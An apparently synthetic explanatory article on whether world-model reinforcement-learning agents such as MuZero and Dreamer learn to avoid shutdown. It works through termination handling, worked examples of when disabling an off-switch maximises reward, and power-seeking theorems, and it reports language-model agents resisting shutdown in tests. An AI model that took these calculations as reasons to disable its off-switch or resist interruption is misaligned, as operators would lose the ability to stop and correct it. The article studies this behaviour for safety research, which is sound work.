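# Testing whether agents that plan with learned world models come to avoid being shut down

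## The question and the agents it concerns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the next state of the environment after an action, the reward, and often whether the run will continue. An agent that uses these predictions to choose or learn its actions is called a world-model agent, and it can work out that shutdown would end its rewards. The question is whether such an agent comes to avoid shutdown when it has no human example to copy.

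The question arose because language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text, have interfered with shutdown in tests. In *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents built on these models acted against their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of episodes. But the models were trained on a great deal of human writing about survival and about machines that resist shutdown, so it is hard to tell whether the agents copied their reaction from that writing or calculated it.

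### A corridor with two ends

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains the basic terms with a corridor of five cells. The agent stands in one of the three middle cells, and its position is the state. It has two actions, up and down. A move into the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The run, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches either end cell.

The return is the sum of the agent's rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counted for less. Each step of waiting multiplies a reward by the discount, a number γ between 0 and 1:

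G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent beside the cell with the reward can collect 1 on its next move. From the middle cell it needs two moves, so the same reward counts as 0.9, and from the cell beside the empty end it counts as 0.81. These numbers are the values of the three states. A state's value is the average return the agent can expect from there onward under a given policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The values here are for the best policy, which is to go down every time. If γ were 0, only the cell beside the reward would have any value, while a γ of 1 would give all three cells the same value and the agent would have no reason to hurry. Murphy also interprets the discount as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode will end at the next step. With γ at 0.95 and ten steps a second, the agent's expected life is about two seconds.

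The empty end of the corridor is the relevant one for shutdown. From the cell beside it, moving up is worth 0, because the episode ends with no reward, while moving down is worth 0.81. So the agent avoids the empty end, though nobody put survival into its reward. It still heads straight for the bottom cell, which also ends the episode, so it does not avoid endings in general. If the corridor held no prize and every move gave a reward of -1, the best policy would be to leave by the nearest end. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, makes the general point that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent that would otherwise get a nonzero return gains by either preventing its shutdown or causing it, depending on whether that return is positive or negative.

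A model-free agent learns these values from experience, without an explicit predictive model. Murphy works through a run of Q-learning, a standard model-free method that keeps a table with one value estimate for each action in each state. The first episode corrects only the entry for the step into the rewarded cell, setting it to 1. In the second episode the entry for the previous step rises to 0.9, and in the third the entry for the step before that reaches 0.81, so information about the reward moves back one step per episode. The final table estimates what each action is worth but doesn't record which state it leads to.

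### Two uses for a world model

A world model, unlike the table, predicts what each move does in each cell. An agent that has learned one can compute the 0.81 directly, without waiting several episodes for the reward to propagate back.

An agent can plan with a learned world model either when it chooses an action or earlier, during training. In search, the agent compares imagined action sequences as it chooses, which Murphy calls decision-time planning. In imagination training, the policy trains on trajectories generated by the model, so the agent can later act without searching. Murphy classifies this as background planning.

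The main example of search is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero learned its model without being given the rules of Go, chess or shogi. Before every move, it tries out an action in the model, predicts the reward and the situation that would follow, and continues from there. Where it stops looking ahead, it estimates the value of the rest of the game. It ran 50 of these simulations per search in Atari games and 800 in the board games, then favoured the actions that the search had visited most.

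Dreamer is the main case of imagination training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version whose policy learns purely from trajectories that the world model predicts and then acts "without lookahead planning". The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), reports that Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch without human data. MuZero and Dreamer suit the question well because both learn from their own play, so if either comes to avoid shutdown, it can't have picked up the habit from a novel or a demonstration.

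The distinction between search and imagination training is less clear in practice than in the definitions. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search to a single simulation, so that the policy network alone chose the moves, it still played Atari well. They take this as a sign that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes several hybrids of the two methods, and *Second Thoughts* (2026) studies when a searched action should replace the one a trained policy proposes.

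The timing of planning matters most when the agent faces a situation it has never met, and a new off-switch could well be one. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* warns that policies from background planning are as brittle in unfamiliar situations as model-free ones. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, search can do better because it evaluates the alternatives again at each decision. This requires the model to predict the new situation correctly.

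### Termination, time limits and interruption

An agent can stop in several ways, which differ in how much reward it loses. Termination is an event after which the agent takes no more actions and receives no more reward. Researchers usually model it as an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and always gives zero reward.

A time limit ends an episode just as termination does, but the learning algorithm treats the two differently. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a software library that standardises the environments agents train in, separates termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached, from truncation, which happens when time runs out. The value after termination is 0, whereas after truncation the algorithm uses its estimate of the last state's value. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the example of a car race. If the last lap ends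 in termination, the agent can cross the line in a way that would wreck the car a moment later, because nothing after the finish counts. If it ends in truncation, the agent drives as though the race will continue.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when a programmer confuses a time limit with a true ending. Their grid has one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, each move subtracts 1, and every episode stops after three steps. An agent that treats the time limit as a true ending, and has no clock, heads for the nearest goal even when it cannot get there in time. An agent that counts the reward it expects after the cut-off learns to go for the goal worth 50. With the same correction, a simulated hopping robot trained in episodes of 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based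 Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this correction as standard.

How a programmer records shutdowns can decide whether an agent has any reason to avoid them. Pardo and colleagues recommend that the value estimate keep counting expected future reward past any cut-off that does not come from the environment itself, and an operator's stop could easily count as such a cut-off. If shutdowns are recorded that way, the agent's value estimate ignores the reward it would lose by being shut down. Its failure to avoid shutdown is then very little evidence that such agents don't learn to do so.

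Interruption is an outside intervention that temporarily or permanently stops or overrides the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to have a graduated range of such interventions, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination, none of which the agent should be able to tamper with. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses Orseau and Armstrong's formal version, in which an outside policy has some probability of choosing the action in place of the agent's own policy. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the interruption is a floor tile that has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends. An agent held there still exists but can no longer reach its goal, so it loses the goal's reward just as it would if it were terminated. A pause reduces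 the reward's value by less, and the size of the reduction depends on the discount factor γ. If time steps still count during the pause, waiting ten steps reduces a later reward to about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and to about 90% at γ = 0.99.

"Shutdown" is an odd name for any of this, because in ordinary training a terminal state leads to a reset, and the same program starts again a moment later. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with endings after which the agent has no continuation within its own world model and no outside reset to bring it back. That difference is real for the program, but the agent's return is calculated the same way in both cases. It stops at the end of the episode, so rewards from the next episode don't make up for those lost in this one.

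### One detour, four causes

Self-preservation here means behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown or interruption, whatever causes that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also define it by behaviour and make no claim about intent, though their definition is wider and covers replacement, restriction and retraining. They leave intent out because an agent that is only playing a character with a survival instinct can still do harm once it has tools. A behavioural definition suits measurement, but it leaves open why the agent acted, and the same act can have quite different causes.

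A hypothetical robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying a parcel down a hallway. The straight route takes four moves but crosses an off-switch, a floor panel that cuts the robot's power half the time it rolls across. The robot takes a six-move route around the panel instead.

The robot may avoid the panel because its designer gives it a small reward at every step for staying on, which makes survival part of its task. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on standard simulated-robot tasks that include such a bonus, and with γ set to 1 they saw an agent actively stay in place and collect it.

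The agent may instead have learned the detour by trial and error. On many runs it rolled across the panel, some of those runs ended early, and its estimate of the reward from the straight route fell below its estimate for the long one. It can learn this without representing a switch. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) makes the same point about an agent with a human operator and a big red button. While exploring, the agent may lock a door or disable the operator, which leads to longer trials and more reward whether or not it has any information about the button.

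A robot that learns by copying people can come to avoid shutdown without any reward. Suppose people first drove it by remote control and steered around the panel that shuts it down, because restarting it was a nuisance. The robot would copy their path, including the detour. This is imitated self-preservation. A language model would copy text rather than a path.

Planned self-preservation occurs because the agent's world model predicts that shutdown would reduce its reward. The agent is rewarded only for delivering the parcel. At γ = 0.9, a delivery is worth 0.73 by the straight route, which takes four moves, and 0.59 by the detour, which takes six. The world model predicts a 50% chance of a power cut on the panel, which lowers the value of the straight route to 0.36, so the agent chooses the detour. It would do so at any predicted chance above 19%.

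A survival bonus is part of the robot's reward, while trial and error, copying and planning are ways it can come to avoid the panel. A planner with a bonus would avoid the panel because of both the bonus and the planning, so a test for planning should keep survival out of the reward. Trial and error is harder to separate from planning, because the runs that lower an entry in a table can also teach a world model what the panel does.

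The difference shows when an engineer disconnects the panel and corrects the world model, but the robot gets no new runs to learn from. A robot that searches before acting now compares 0.73 for the straight route with 0.59 for the detour, and rolls straight across. A robot that learned from experience or from its drivers still goes around. A robot that trained in imagination also goes around for a while, because its policy will change only after more practice in the corrected model. Its detour counts as planned because it came from a loss of reward predicted during training.

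## How termination enters the calculations of MuZero and Dreamer

The parcel robot took its detour because its world model predicted that the panel cuts the power half the time. MuZero and Dreamer have to learn such predictions from their own runs. Dreamer has a separate output that estimates whether the episode will continue. MuZero has no such output, so whatever it learns about endings has to appear in its predictions of reward and value.

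### MuZero's networks and search

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks. The representation network turns recent observations into a set of numbers called the hidden state. In Atari, its input is the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and outputs the reward for that action and the next hidden state. The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy. MuZero looks five moves ahead by applying the dynamics network five times, without generating any screen images.

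Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero's three networks to match only rewards, values and policies, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the result a value-equivalent model. An off-switch on the wall will affect the hidden state only if it helps to predict one of those quantities. If the switch has never stopped the agent, the hidden state may contain no information about it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* reports on a version of MuZero that also learned to predict observations. That version's model was slightly more accurate, but its behaviour was much the same.

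Before each real move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures with a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current hidden state and follows branches that already exist. At every branching point it takes the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + k · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average return that earlier simulations found after action a. P(a) is the probability that the policy gives to a. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a at this point, and N is the total for all actions there. The factor k is 1.25 plus a term that stays below 0.05 in searches of up to 800 simulations. So the score favours actions with a high average return, and actions that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried.

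When a simulation reaches an action that is not yet in the tree, the dynamics network computes the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction network estimates that state's value. MuZero then adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value at its end, and averages the total into Q for each action on the path. *OptionZero* (2025), which extends MuZero to plan with learned sequences of actions, divides this procedure into selection, expansion and backup. Each simulation adds one state to the tree, so a search with 50 simulations can reach at most 50 steps ahead, and much less if the simulations are split among several actions.

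MuZero also rescales Q so that the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The expected loss from a stop therefore matters only relative to the other differences in value in the tree. If there are no others, even a small expected loss can span the whole range.

MuZero chooses its real move according to how often its search tried each action. Early in Atari training, if the search tries one action 40 times and the only alternative 10 times, the first has an 80% chance of being chosen. In the last quarter of training, the same counts give it a 99.6% chance, because Schrittwieser and colleagues make the choice favour the most-tried action more strongly as training goes on. If the search favours blocking an off switch this strongly, the trained agent will block it nearly every time.

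But the search may never try the blocking action. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) points out that MuZero, unlike older tree searches, lets the policy guide which actions it simulates. Suppose that 49 simulations have all gone to one action and that its Q is the highest in the tree. By the formula above, an untried action needs a P of about 13% to get the fiftieth simulation. In a search of 800 simulations, about 3% is enough. Schrittwieser and colleagues also observe that the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games, so an action that the agent has stopped exploring can disappear from its searches too. During training, MuZero counteracts this by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of a quarter, so that the search sometimes tries a neglected action.

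### How MuZero learns that a stop is worth nothing

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, was given the rules of its games, so its search stopped at finished positions and used the true result. MuZero has to learn where games end, and its search treats a finished position like any other. The search can therefore continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same value. Schrittwieser and colleagues train it to do so by treating terminal states as absorbing.

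They released pseudocode that shows the procedure, and the GitHub user ipsec reposted it as *MuZero pseudocode*. In Atari, the value prediction for a state learns from this target:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

Here u stands for the real rewards, ν is the value the search estimated ten steps later, and γ is 0.997. If the game ends within those ten steps, there is no later search value, and the target contains only the rewards received before the end. For states past the end, the target is 0. The target for a state one step before a shutdown is therefore just the last reward, even if the agent would otherwise have earned hundreds of points. A shutdown more than ten steps away lowers a state's target indirectly, by lowering the search value included in it.

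The dynamics network learns which actions lead to an ending from short stretches of real play. MuZero picks a state from a stored game, feeds the model the next five actions the agent took, and compares each prediction with what happened. If a shutdown falls within those five steps, the model learns that the action before it leads to a hidden state with a value of 0. The pseudocode gives no reward target for steps after the game's last reward, so the model's reward predictions for those steps depend on how the network generalises.

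MuZero's search often continues past the end of a game. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) counted the states beyond the end in MuZero's search trees for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game. Their share rose within about five moves of the end and in larger searches, such as those with 1,600 simulations. Near a shutdown, MuZero may therefore spend much of its search on states that can't occur. This does little harm as long as the network predicts zero value for them. If it wrongly predicts further reward, the agent underestimates how much reward it would lose by being shut down and has less reason to avoid it.

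MuZero's pseudocode also cuts off an Atari game after 27,000 moves, about half an hour of play, and treats the states after the cut-off like those after a real ending. It doesn't include the kind of correction that Pardo and colleagues recommend for time limits. If an operator's stop simply cut the stored game short, the states after it would also get a value of 0, so MuZero trained this way has a reason to avoid the stop.

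In board games, by contrast, the only reward comes at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. A shutdown recorded with no result would leave the agent worse off if it was winning and better off if it was losing.

MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic. It predicts one next state for each action, so it can't represent the power staying on in four cases out of five and failing in the fifth. Suppose a panel stops the robot on a fifth of its crossings, and the robot can expect a return of 100 whenever it gets across. The value targets for the hidden state after the panel will be near 100 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, so the learned value will settle near 80. MuZero needs only this average to decide whether to cross.

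### Dreamer's continuation predictor

Dreamer's world model has a recurrent state h, which summarises the past, and a random sample z, which represents the present. At each step the model computes a new h from the previous h, z and action. During training on real episodes, an encoder produces z from h and the current image. Imagined episodes have no image, so a dynamics predictor produces z from h alone. Other networks then use h and z to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image. Since z is random, the same action can lead to different imagined futures, and a power cut may occur in only some of them.

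Dreamer has to reconstruct its images, so its state can include a visible switch before the switch has ever affected a reward. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer's representations without the reconstruction signal, and separately without the reward and value signals. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Reconstruction gives Dreamer an advantage over MuZero when the agent has seen a switch many times but nobody has yet used it. Dreamer still needs the continuation predictor to learn what the switch does.

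The predictor learns from recorded episodes, in which a flag c is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. It estimates the probability that c is 1 using logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. In *Minecraft*, for example, an episode lasts until the player dies or 36,000 steps have passed, so the model can learn which situations lead to death.

Endings are rare in the data because each episode has only one. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) addressed this in DreamerV2, the previous version, which they trained on sequences of 50 steps. Whenever a randomly chosen sequence would have run past the end of the episode, they moved it back to finish on the last step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, this raises the share of sequences that contain the ending from about 0.1% to 5%. Examples of shutdown will still be scarce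 if an operator stops only one episode in a hundred.

DreamerV2 expressed the same information as a discount of 0.999 for ordinary steps and 0 for the last one. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the documentation of a widely available implementation, describes continuation as a learned probability that "replaces a fixed survival assumption", but lists the predictor as optional. If a programmer leaves it out, every imagined run continues, and termination as such does not lower the agent's imagined return. An experimenter would therefore learn very little from finding that such an agent does not avoid shutdown.

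An interruption that doesn't end the episode affects Dreamer through its predicted rewards. If a floor tile freezes the robot but the episode continues, the continuation flag c stays at 1 and the predicted rewards fall to 0, so Dreamer can learn to avoid the tile without predicting any termination.

### The return formula

Dreamer learns to act with two further networks. The actor is its policy, and the critic estimates value. Training starts from states in stored experience, from which the world model and the actor together generate imagined runs with a horizon of 16 steps. For each imagined step, Dreamer computes a return:

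Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Rₜ is the estimated return from step t onward, and rₜ is the predicted reward at that step. The discount γ is 0.997. The continuation flag cₜ records whether the episode goes on after step t. It is 1 or 0 in the recorded data, but a probability in between can replace it when the model's prediction is uncertain. The critic's estimate of the next state's value is vₜ₊₁, and Rₜ₊₁ is the return computed from the next imagined step. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the balance between vₜ₊₁ and Rₜ₊₁. Dreamer would use the critic's estimate after a single step if λ were 0, and only at the horizon, after adding up all the imagined rewards, if λ were 1. At the horizon, R equals v. DreamerV2 set λ to 0.95.

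The journal article on DreamerV3 has vₜ where the formula above has vₜ₊₁. The 2023 version by Hafner and colleagues and the DreamerV2 paper both have vₜ₊₁. Only vₜ₊₁ makes sense, because with vₜ and a λ of 0, the value of a state would depend on its own reward and not on anything that comes after it. Two recent variants, *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) and *R2-Dreamer* (2026), also have vₜ₊₁. Both change how the world model forms its representations but train the actor and critic as DreamerV3 does.

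When the model predicts a certain stop, c is 0. Everything inside the square brackets then drops out, however large it was:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ · 0 · […] = rₜ

A stop several steps ahead has the same effect on all the rewards behind it. With λ at 1, the formula expands to

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜrₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜcₜ₊₁rₜ₊₂ + …

The formula multiplies each reward by every continuation flag before it, so a single zero removes all the rewards that follow. It has no term for survival, so termination lowers the return only by removing rewards the agent expected to collect.

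Most of that loss comes from the critic's estimates. For an agent that earns a steady reward with γ at 0.997, about 95% of the return lies more than 16 steps ahead, beyond the end of every imagined run. The estimated loss from shutdown therefore depends heavily on how well the critic has learned to predict later rewards.

The actor then learns to favour actions whose return exceeds the critic's estimate. Dreamer divides the difference by the spread of typical returns when that spread is greater than 1, and adds a bonus for random behaviour, with a weight of only 0.0003, to keep the actor exploring. If one of two actions is better by a thousandth of the spread, it should therefore end up with about 97% of the probability. So once Dreamer has learned that a stop slightly lowers its return, the bonus will have almost no effect on whether it avoids the stop.

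### When disabling the switch pays

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step for sorting parcels, with γ = 0.99. If it can continue indefinitely, its value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. It then reaches an off-switch that an operator may press at this step but never again. The robot can carry on or spend the step disabling the switch. It sorts no parcel during this step in either case, and disabling the switch gives it a reward of −2.

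Suppose the world model gives an 80% chance that the robot will keep running if it carries on, and is certain that it will keep running if it disables the switch. The two choices are then worth

carry on: 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 × 100 = 79.2

disable: -2 + 0.99 × 1 × 100 = 97

The robot should disable the switch. Dreamer predicts the reward and the continuation probability from the state that an action leads to, so these are the values of two possible next states. At the moment of choice, both are multiplied by another 0.99, which doesn't change their order. MuZero gets the same numbers without a continuation probability because it has learned a value of 80 for the state after carrying on.

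If p is the chance of being stopped, carrying on is worth 99(1 − p). This falls below 97, the value of disabling the switch, once p exceeds 2/99, or about 2%. In general, disabling the switch gives more expected reward when the chance of a stop is greater than the reward lost by disabling it, divided by γ times the value of running without interruption. This threshold depends heavily on γ. With γ at 0.997, the figure that Dreamer uses and MuZero uses in Atari, the value of running without interruption is 333 and the threshold is 0.6%. With γ at 0.9, that value is 10 and the threshold rises to 22%.

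The threshold is much lower if the operator might press the switch at every step and not just once. At a 20% risk per step, carrying on is worth only 3.8, while permanently disabling the switch is still worth 97. Disabling it becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 0.02% per step, or one in 4,850. A patient agent can therefore have a reason to disable a switch that the operator almost never uses.

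Disabling the shutdown mechanism doesn't have to work reliably either. If the agent faces a single 20% risk of shutdown, an attempt that reduces reward by 2 is worth making even if it succeeds just over 10% of the time.

The robot's preference for disabling the switch doesn't depend on the reward of 1 per step, which could be seen as a reward for survival. The figures of 79.2 and 97 would be the same if the robot earned nothing per step and instead expected a single reward beyond the switch, worth 100 to it at the next step. If that reward were worth only 1, the robot would leave the switch alone even if the stop were certain, since disabling the switch would bring -2 + 0.99 = -1.01 and being stopped would bring 0.

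The thresholds are so low that small errors in the continuation predictor can change the decision. If the true chance of a stop is 5% but the model predicts 1%, the robot values carrying on at 98 and leaves the switch alone. Errors in ordinary situations matter too. If the model predicts a 1% chance of an ending at every normal step when the true chance is zero, the value of carrying on falls from 100 to about 50. The threshold for disabling the switch then doubles to 4%, because a robot that expects to stop soon anyway loses less if an operator stops it.

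### What planned avoidance requires

The robot's avoidance counts as planned only if its model represents the stop and its search or value estimate extends far enough ahead to include it. The robot also needs an action that prevents the stop, and its model has to predict that the action will work. As in the arithmetic above, the robot must also stand to lose more reward from the stop than from preventing it.

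An agent trained from scratch usually learns to represent a shutdown by being shut down, and somebody has to record the event as an ending or as a loss of reward. This can mix trial and error with planning, because Dreamer's critic learns partly from real episodes. Hafner and colleagues train the critic on imagined runs with a weight of 1 and on stored experience with a weight of 0.3, so a real shutdown can lower the critic's estimates without appearing in an imagined run. The actor learns only from imagined runs, but the returns in those runs include the critic's estimates, so real shutdowns can affect the actor too.

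A stop can affect the agent's value estimates even when it lies beyond the search or the imagined run. If the panel is 100 steps away, a 16-step run from the agent's current state can't reach it, but other runs will start from stored states near the panel. The critic learns from those runs that states near the panel are worth less, and over many updates the lower values spread back along the route. MuZero's value targets spread them back in the same way, over stretches of ten steps.

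An agent can predict its shutdown perfectly and still not avoid it if none of its actions can prevent or delay the shutdown. A stop that always comes at step 1,000 reduces the return of every option, though the agent might hurry to collect reward before then. An experiment therefore has to include a way to block or delay the stop, and the agent has to have tried it often enough for the model to learn the result.

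A world model can also combine facts from separate runs. Suppose that on some runs the robot pulled a lever and a lamp went out, but it never went near the panel. On other runs the lamp was already out at the start, and the robot crossed the panel without losing power. The robot has never pulled the lever and then crossed, but a model that has learned both facts can predict that pulling the lever makes the crossing safe. A method that keeps a simple table of action values, such as Q-learning, can also combine the two facts, because it bases the lever's value on the best value recorded for the state that follows. But it updates the lever's value only when it processes a pull of the lever. If all the lever runs came before the safe crossings, that value stays out of date until the robot pulls the lever again or the program replays an old pull from memory. Pulling the lever on the first approach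 to the panel is therefore good evidence of planning only if a model-free agent with the same runs and the same replay fails to do so.

### Does Dreamer plan?

Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer's world model "enables planning", although the agent doesn't look ahead when it acts. The DreamerV2 paper likewise uses the term "planning horizon" when describing training. So the developers use "planning" for what happens in imagination, before the agent has to choose an action.

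There is a reasonable case against saying that Dreamer plans. The DreamerV2 paper describes a world model as something that can substitute for the environment while an agent learns its behaviour. If a perfect simulator replaced the model, the actor and critic would be learning by trial and error, which few people would call planning. When Dreamer encounters a real switch, its actor only responds as it was trained to.

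But the trials were imaginary, which matters for explaining why the agent avoids shutdown. The actor can learn from a predicted loss to go around the panel before the robot has ever done so in reality. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

Dreamer's avoidance of shutdown should count as planned to the extent that it comes from the model's predictions. Some of it may instead come from the critic's training on real episodes. If an agent whose imagined runs never ended would have shown the same avoidance, something other than predicted termination was responsible.

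MuZero combines search with a learned policy. The policy trains on targets that the search produces, so avoidance first found by search can become a trained response. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches old games again with the newest model and uses the results for 80% of its policy updates. It can therefore learn from imagined consequences to avoid a switch in situations it met long ago, much as Dreamer does. Only experiments can settle whether the search still matters once the policy has learned from it.

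MuZero and Dreamer still differ when the model can predict a stop that the policy has never trained on. MuZero can plan a response before its next move if its search tries the right action. Unless Dreamer's actor happens to generalise from other situations, the agent must first store an encounter with the switch and train on imagined runs that start from it, so an operator who uses the switch on that first encounter will meet no planned resistance.

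## What theorems predict about reward-maximising agents

The sorting robot disabled its switch because of the numbers in that one example, but several researchers have proved more general results about when a reward-maximising agent will avoid shutdown. Nearly all of these results assume that the agent always takes the best action, so they apply to a world-model agent whose training has fully succeeded.

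### Death as zero reward

AIXI is an idealised mathematical planner that no computer could run. It considers every environment a program could generate, treats the simpler ones as more likely, revises those likelihoods with each observation, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how AIXI and related agents would treat their own death, which they define as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions.

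AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death, which would be 20% if AIXI gave one observation a 50% chance, another 30%, and all others zero. Dreamer would represent the same situation with a continuation probability of 0.8.

They proved that, for an agent that maximises value, this kind of death is equivalent to a permanent state with a reward of 0. The expected return is a sum over possible histories, each weighted by its probability. Including the permanent state adds histories in which the agent is dead, but these add only zeros to the sum, so every policy keeps the same value. An agent can therefore account for death without representing it explicitly, and MuZero does so.

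Martin and colleagues then consider an agent that already knows its environment. An action that leads to certain, immediate death is worth 0. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a value other than 0, that action is worth more than death, so the agent avoids death. If every reward is negative, staying alive is always worth less than 0, so the agent chooses death. Both theorems cover only certain death. How much an agent will give up to escape a 5% risk of death must still be worked out with calculations like those for the robot.

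The robot's choice reverses in the same way. At 1 per step, disabling the switch was worth 97 and carrying on with a 20% chance of a stop was worth 79.2. Now subtract 2 from the reward for every step after the current one. The robot gets -1 per step, its value without interruption is -100, and the two choices are worth

carry on: 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 × (-100) = -79.2

disable: -2 + 0.99 × 1 × (-100) = -101

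The robot now prefers to risk the stop. It would press the switch itself if it could, because a certain stop is worth 0. Subtracting 2 from the current step as well would lower both figures by 2, so their order would stay the same.

Adding a constant to every reward usually does not change the best policy, because it changes the value of every option equally. It does change the best policy here, because the value of being shut down stays at 0. If the robot also lost 2 for every step after shutdown, being shut down would be worth -200 and carrying on -118.8. Disabling the switch would then be better again, by the original margin of 17.8.

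MuZero and Dreamer are both trained to treat the value after termination as 0, so adding a constant to every reward can reverse whether they prefer to continue or stop. Programmers often subtract a small amount from the reward at each step to make an agent finish sooner, as Pardo and colleagues did in their grid world. An agent with this penalty might move onto an off-switch because its model correctly predicts that stopping will end the penalties.

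Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, since an agent that seeks death would destroy itself once it became capable enough. But Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, point out that such an agent would shut itself down instead of doing its work.

### Learning from a single life

AIXI has to learn about its environment from a single lifetime, and Martin and colleagues proved that this makes it overconfident about its survival.

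Suppose the true risk of death is 20% at every step, and the agent compares this environment with a safe version that produces the same observations in the same proportions but carries no risk. Surviving a step has a probability of 1 in the safe version and 0.8 in the risky one, so each step survived raises the odds in favour of the safe version. If the agent starts with even odds, they reach about 9 to 1 after ten steps and 87 to 1 after twenty. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from that. As long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk on the path it follows therefore tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

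AIXI may still expect to die if it acts differently. Martin and colleagues give the example of a cliff, where walking on is always safe and jumping is always fatal. The agent never jumps, so its experience is the same whether or not the cliff is dangerous, and it can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

Training over many episodes removes this bias because learning continues after a shutdown. The stored episodes include those that a shutdown cut short, so the world model can learn the true risk. The bias could return if the program discards interrupted episodes, or if an agent keeps learning during one long deployment. In either case the model learns only from experience without a shutdown, and an agent that ignores the off-switch may simply have underestimated the risk.

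### What "most reward functions" means

Martin and colleagues' results depend on the sign of the rewards. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to assume as little as possible about the rewards. They proved that in many environments, the best policy avoids shutdown under most reward functions.

The theorems concern finite Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent can never leave the off state, and once there it receives that state's reward, which can be any number, at every step. In the result about shutdown, the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, so only the states where it finally settles matter.

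Suppose the robot can settle in one of three states (off, at its charging dock, or on the warehouse floor), and that the rewards for these are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Two of the six possible orders give the off state the highest reward, which makes shutdown best, and staying on is best under the other four. If there were nine states to settle in besides the off state, staying on would be best under 90% of the orders.

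The proof generalises this count. For any reward function that makes the off state best, swapping the rewards of the off state and the dock produces a function that makes the dock better than the off state. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. Each additional place to settle adds more arrangements that favour staying on.

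Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. A player about to meet a ghost on the left can move left and die, which leads to a single final screen, or move away and keep thousands of other outcomes possible. Under most reward functions the best policy is to move away, even though most of those functions don't resemble the game's score.

"Most" here means most ways of distributing the same rewards among the states. It isn't the probability that a programmer will choose such a reward, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice. They also prove a result that holds at every discount factor, but it requires the options available after one action to include a matching copy of those available after the other. They leave open how the average-reward result extends to discount factors just below 1, such as the 0.997 used in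 MuZero and Dreamer.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He imagines a perfectly rational agent whose desires are chosen at random. He assumes that every outcome is equally desirable on average, that desires are distributed symmetrically around that average, and that how much the agent wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants any other. Under these assumptions, he proves that in a one-off decision the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. He concludes that we shouldn't consider the agent more likely than not to choose to protect its own survival.

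He finds that such an agent leans towards actions with more predictable results. This tendency doesn't necessarily favour survival, because keeping an unusual and disruptive agent alive may make the future less predictable. He also finds that the agent is biased towards preserving its desires and towards keeping more choices open.

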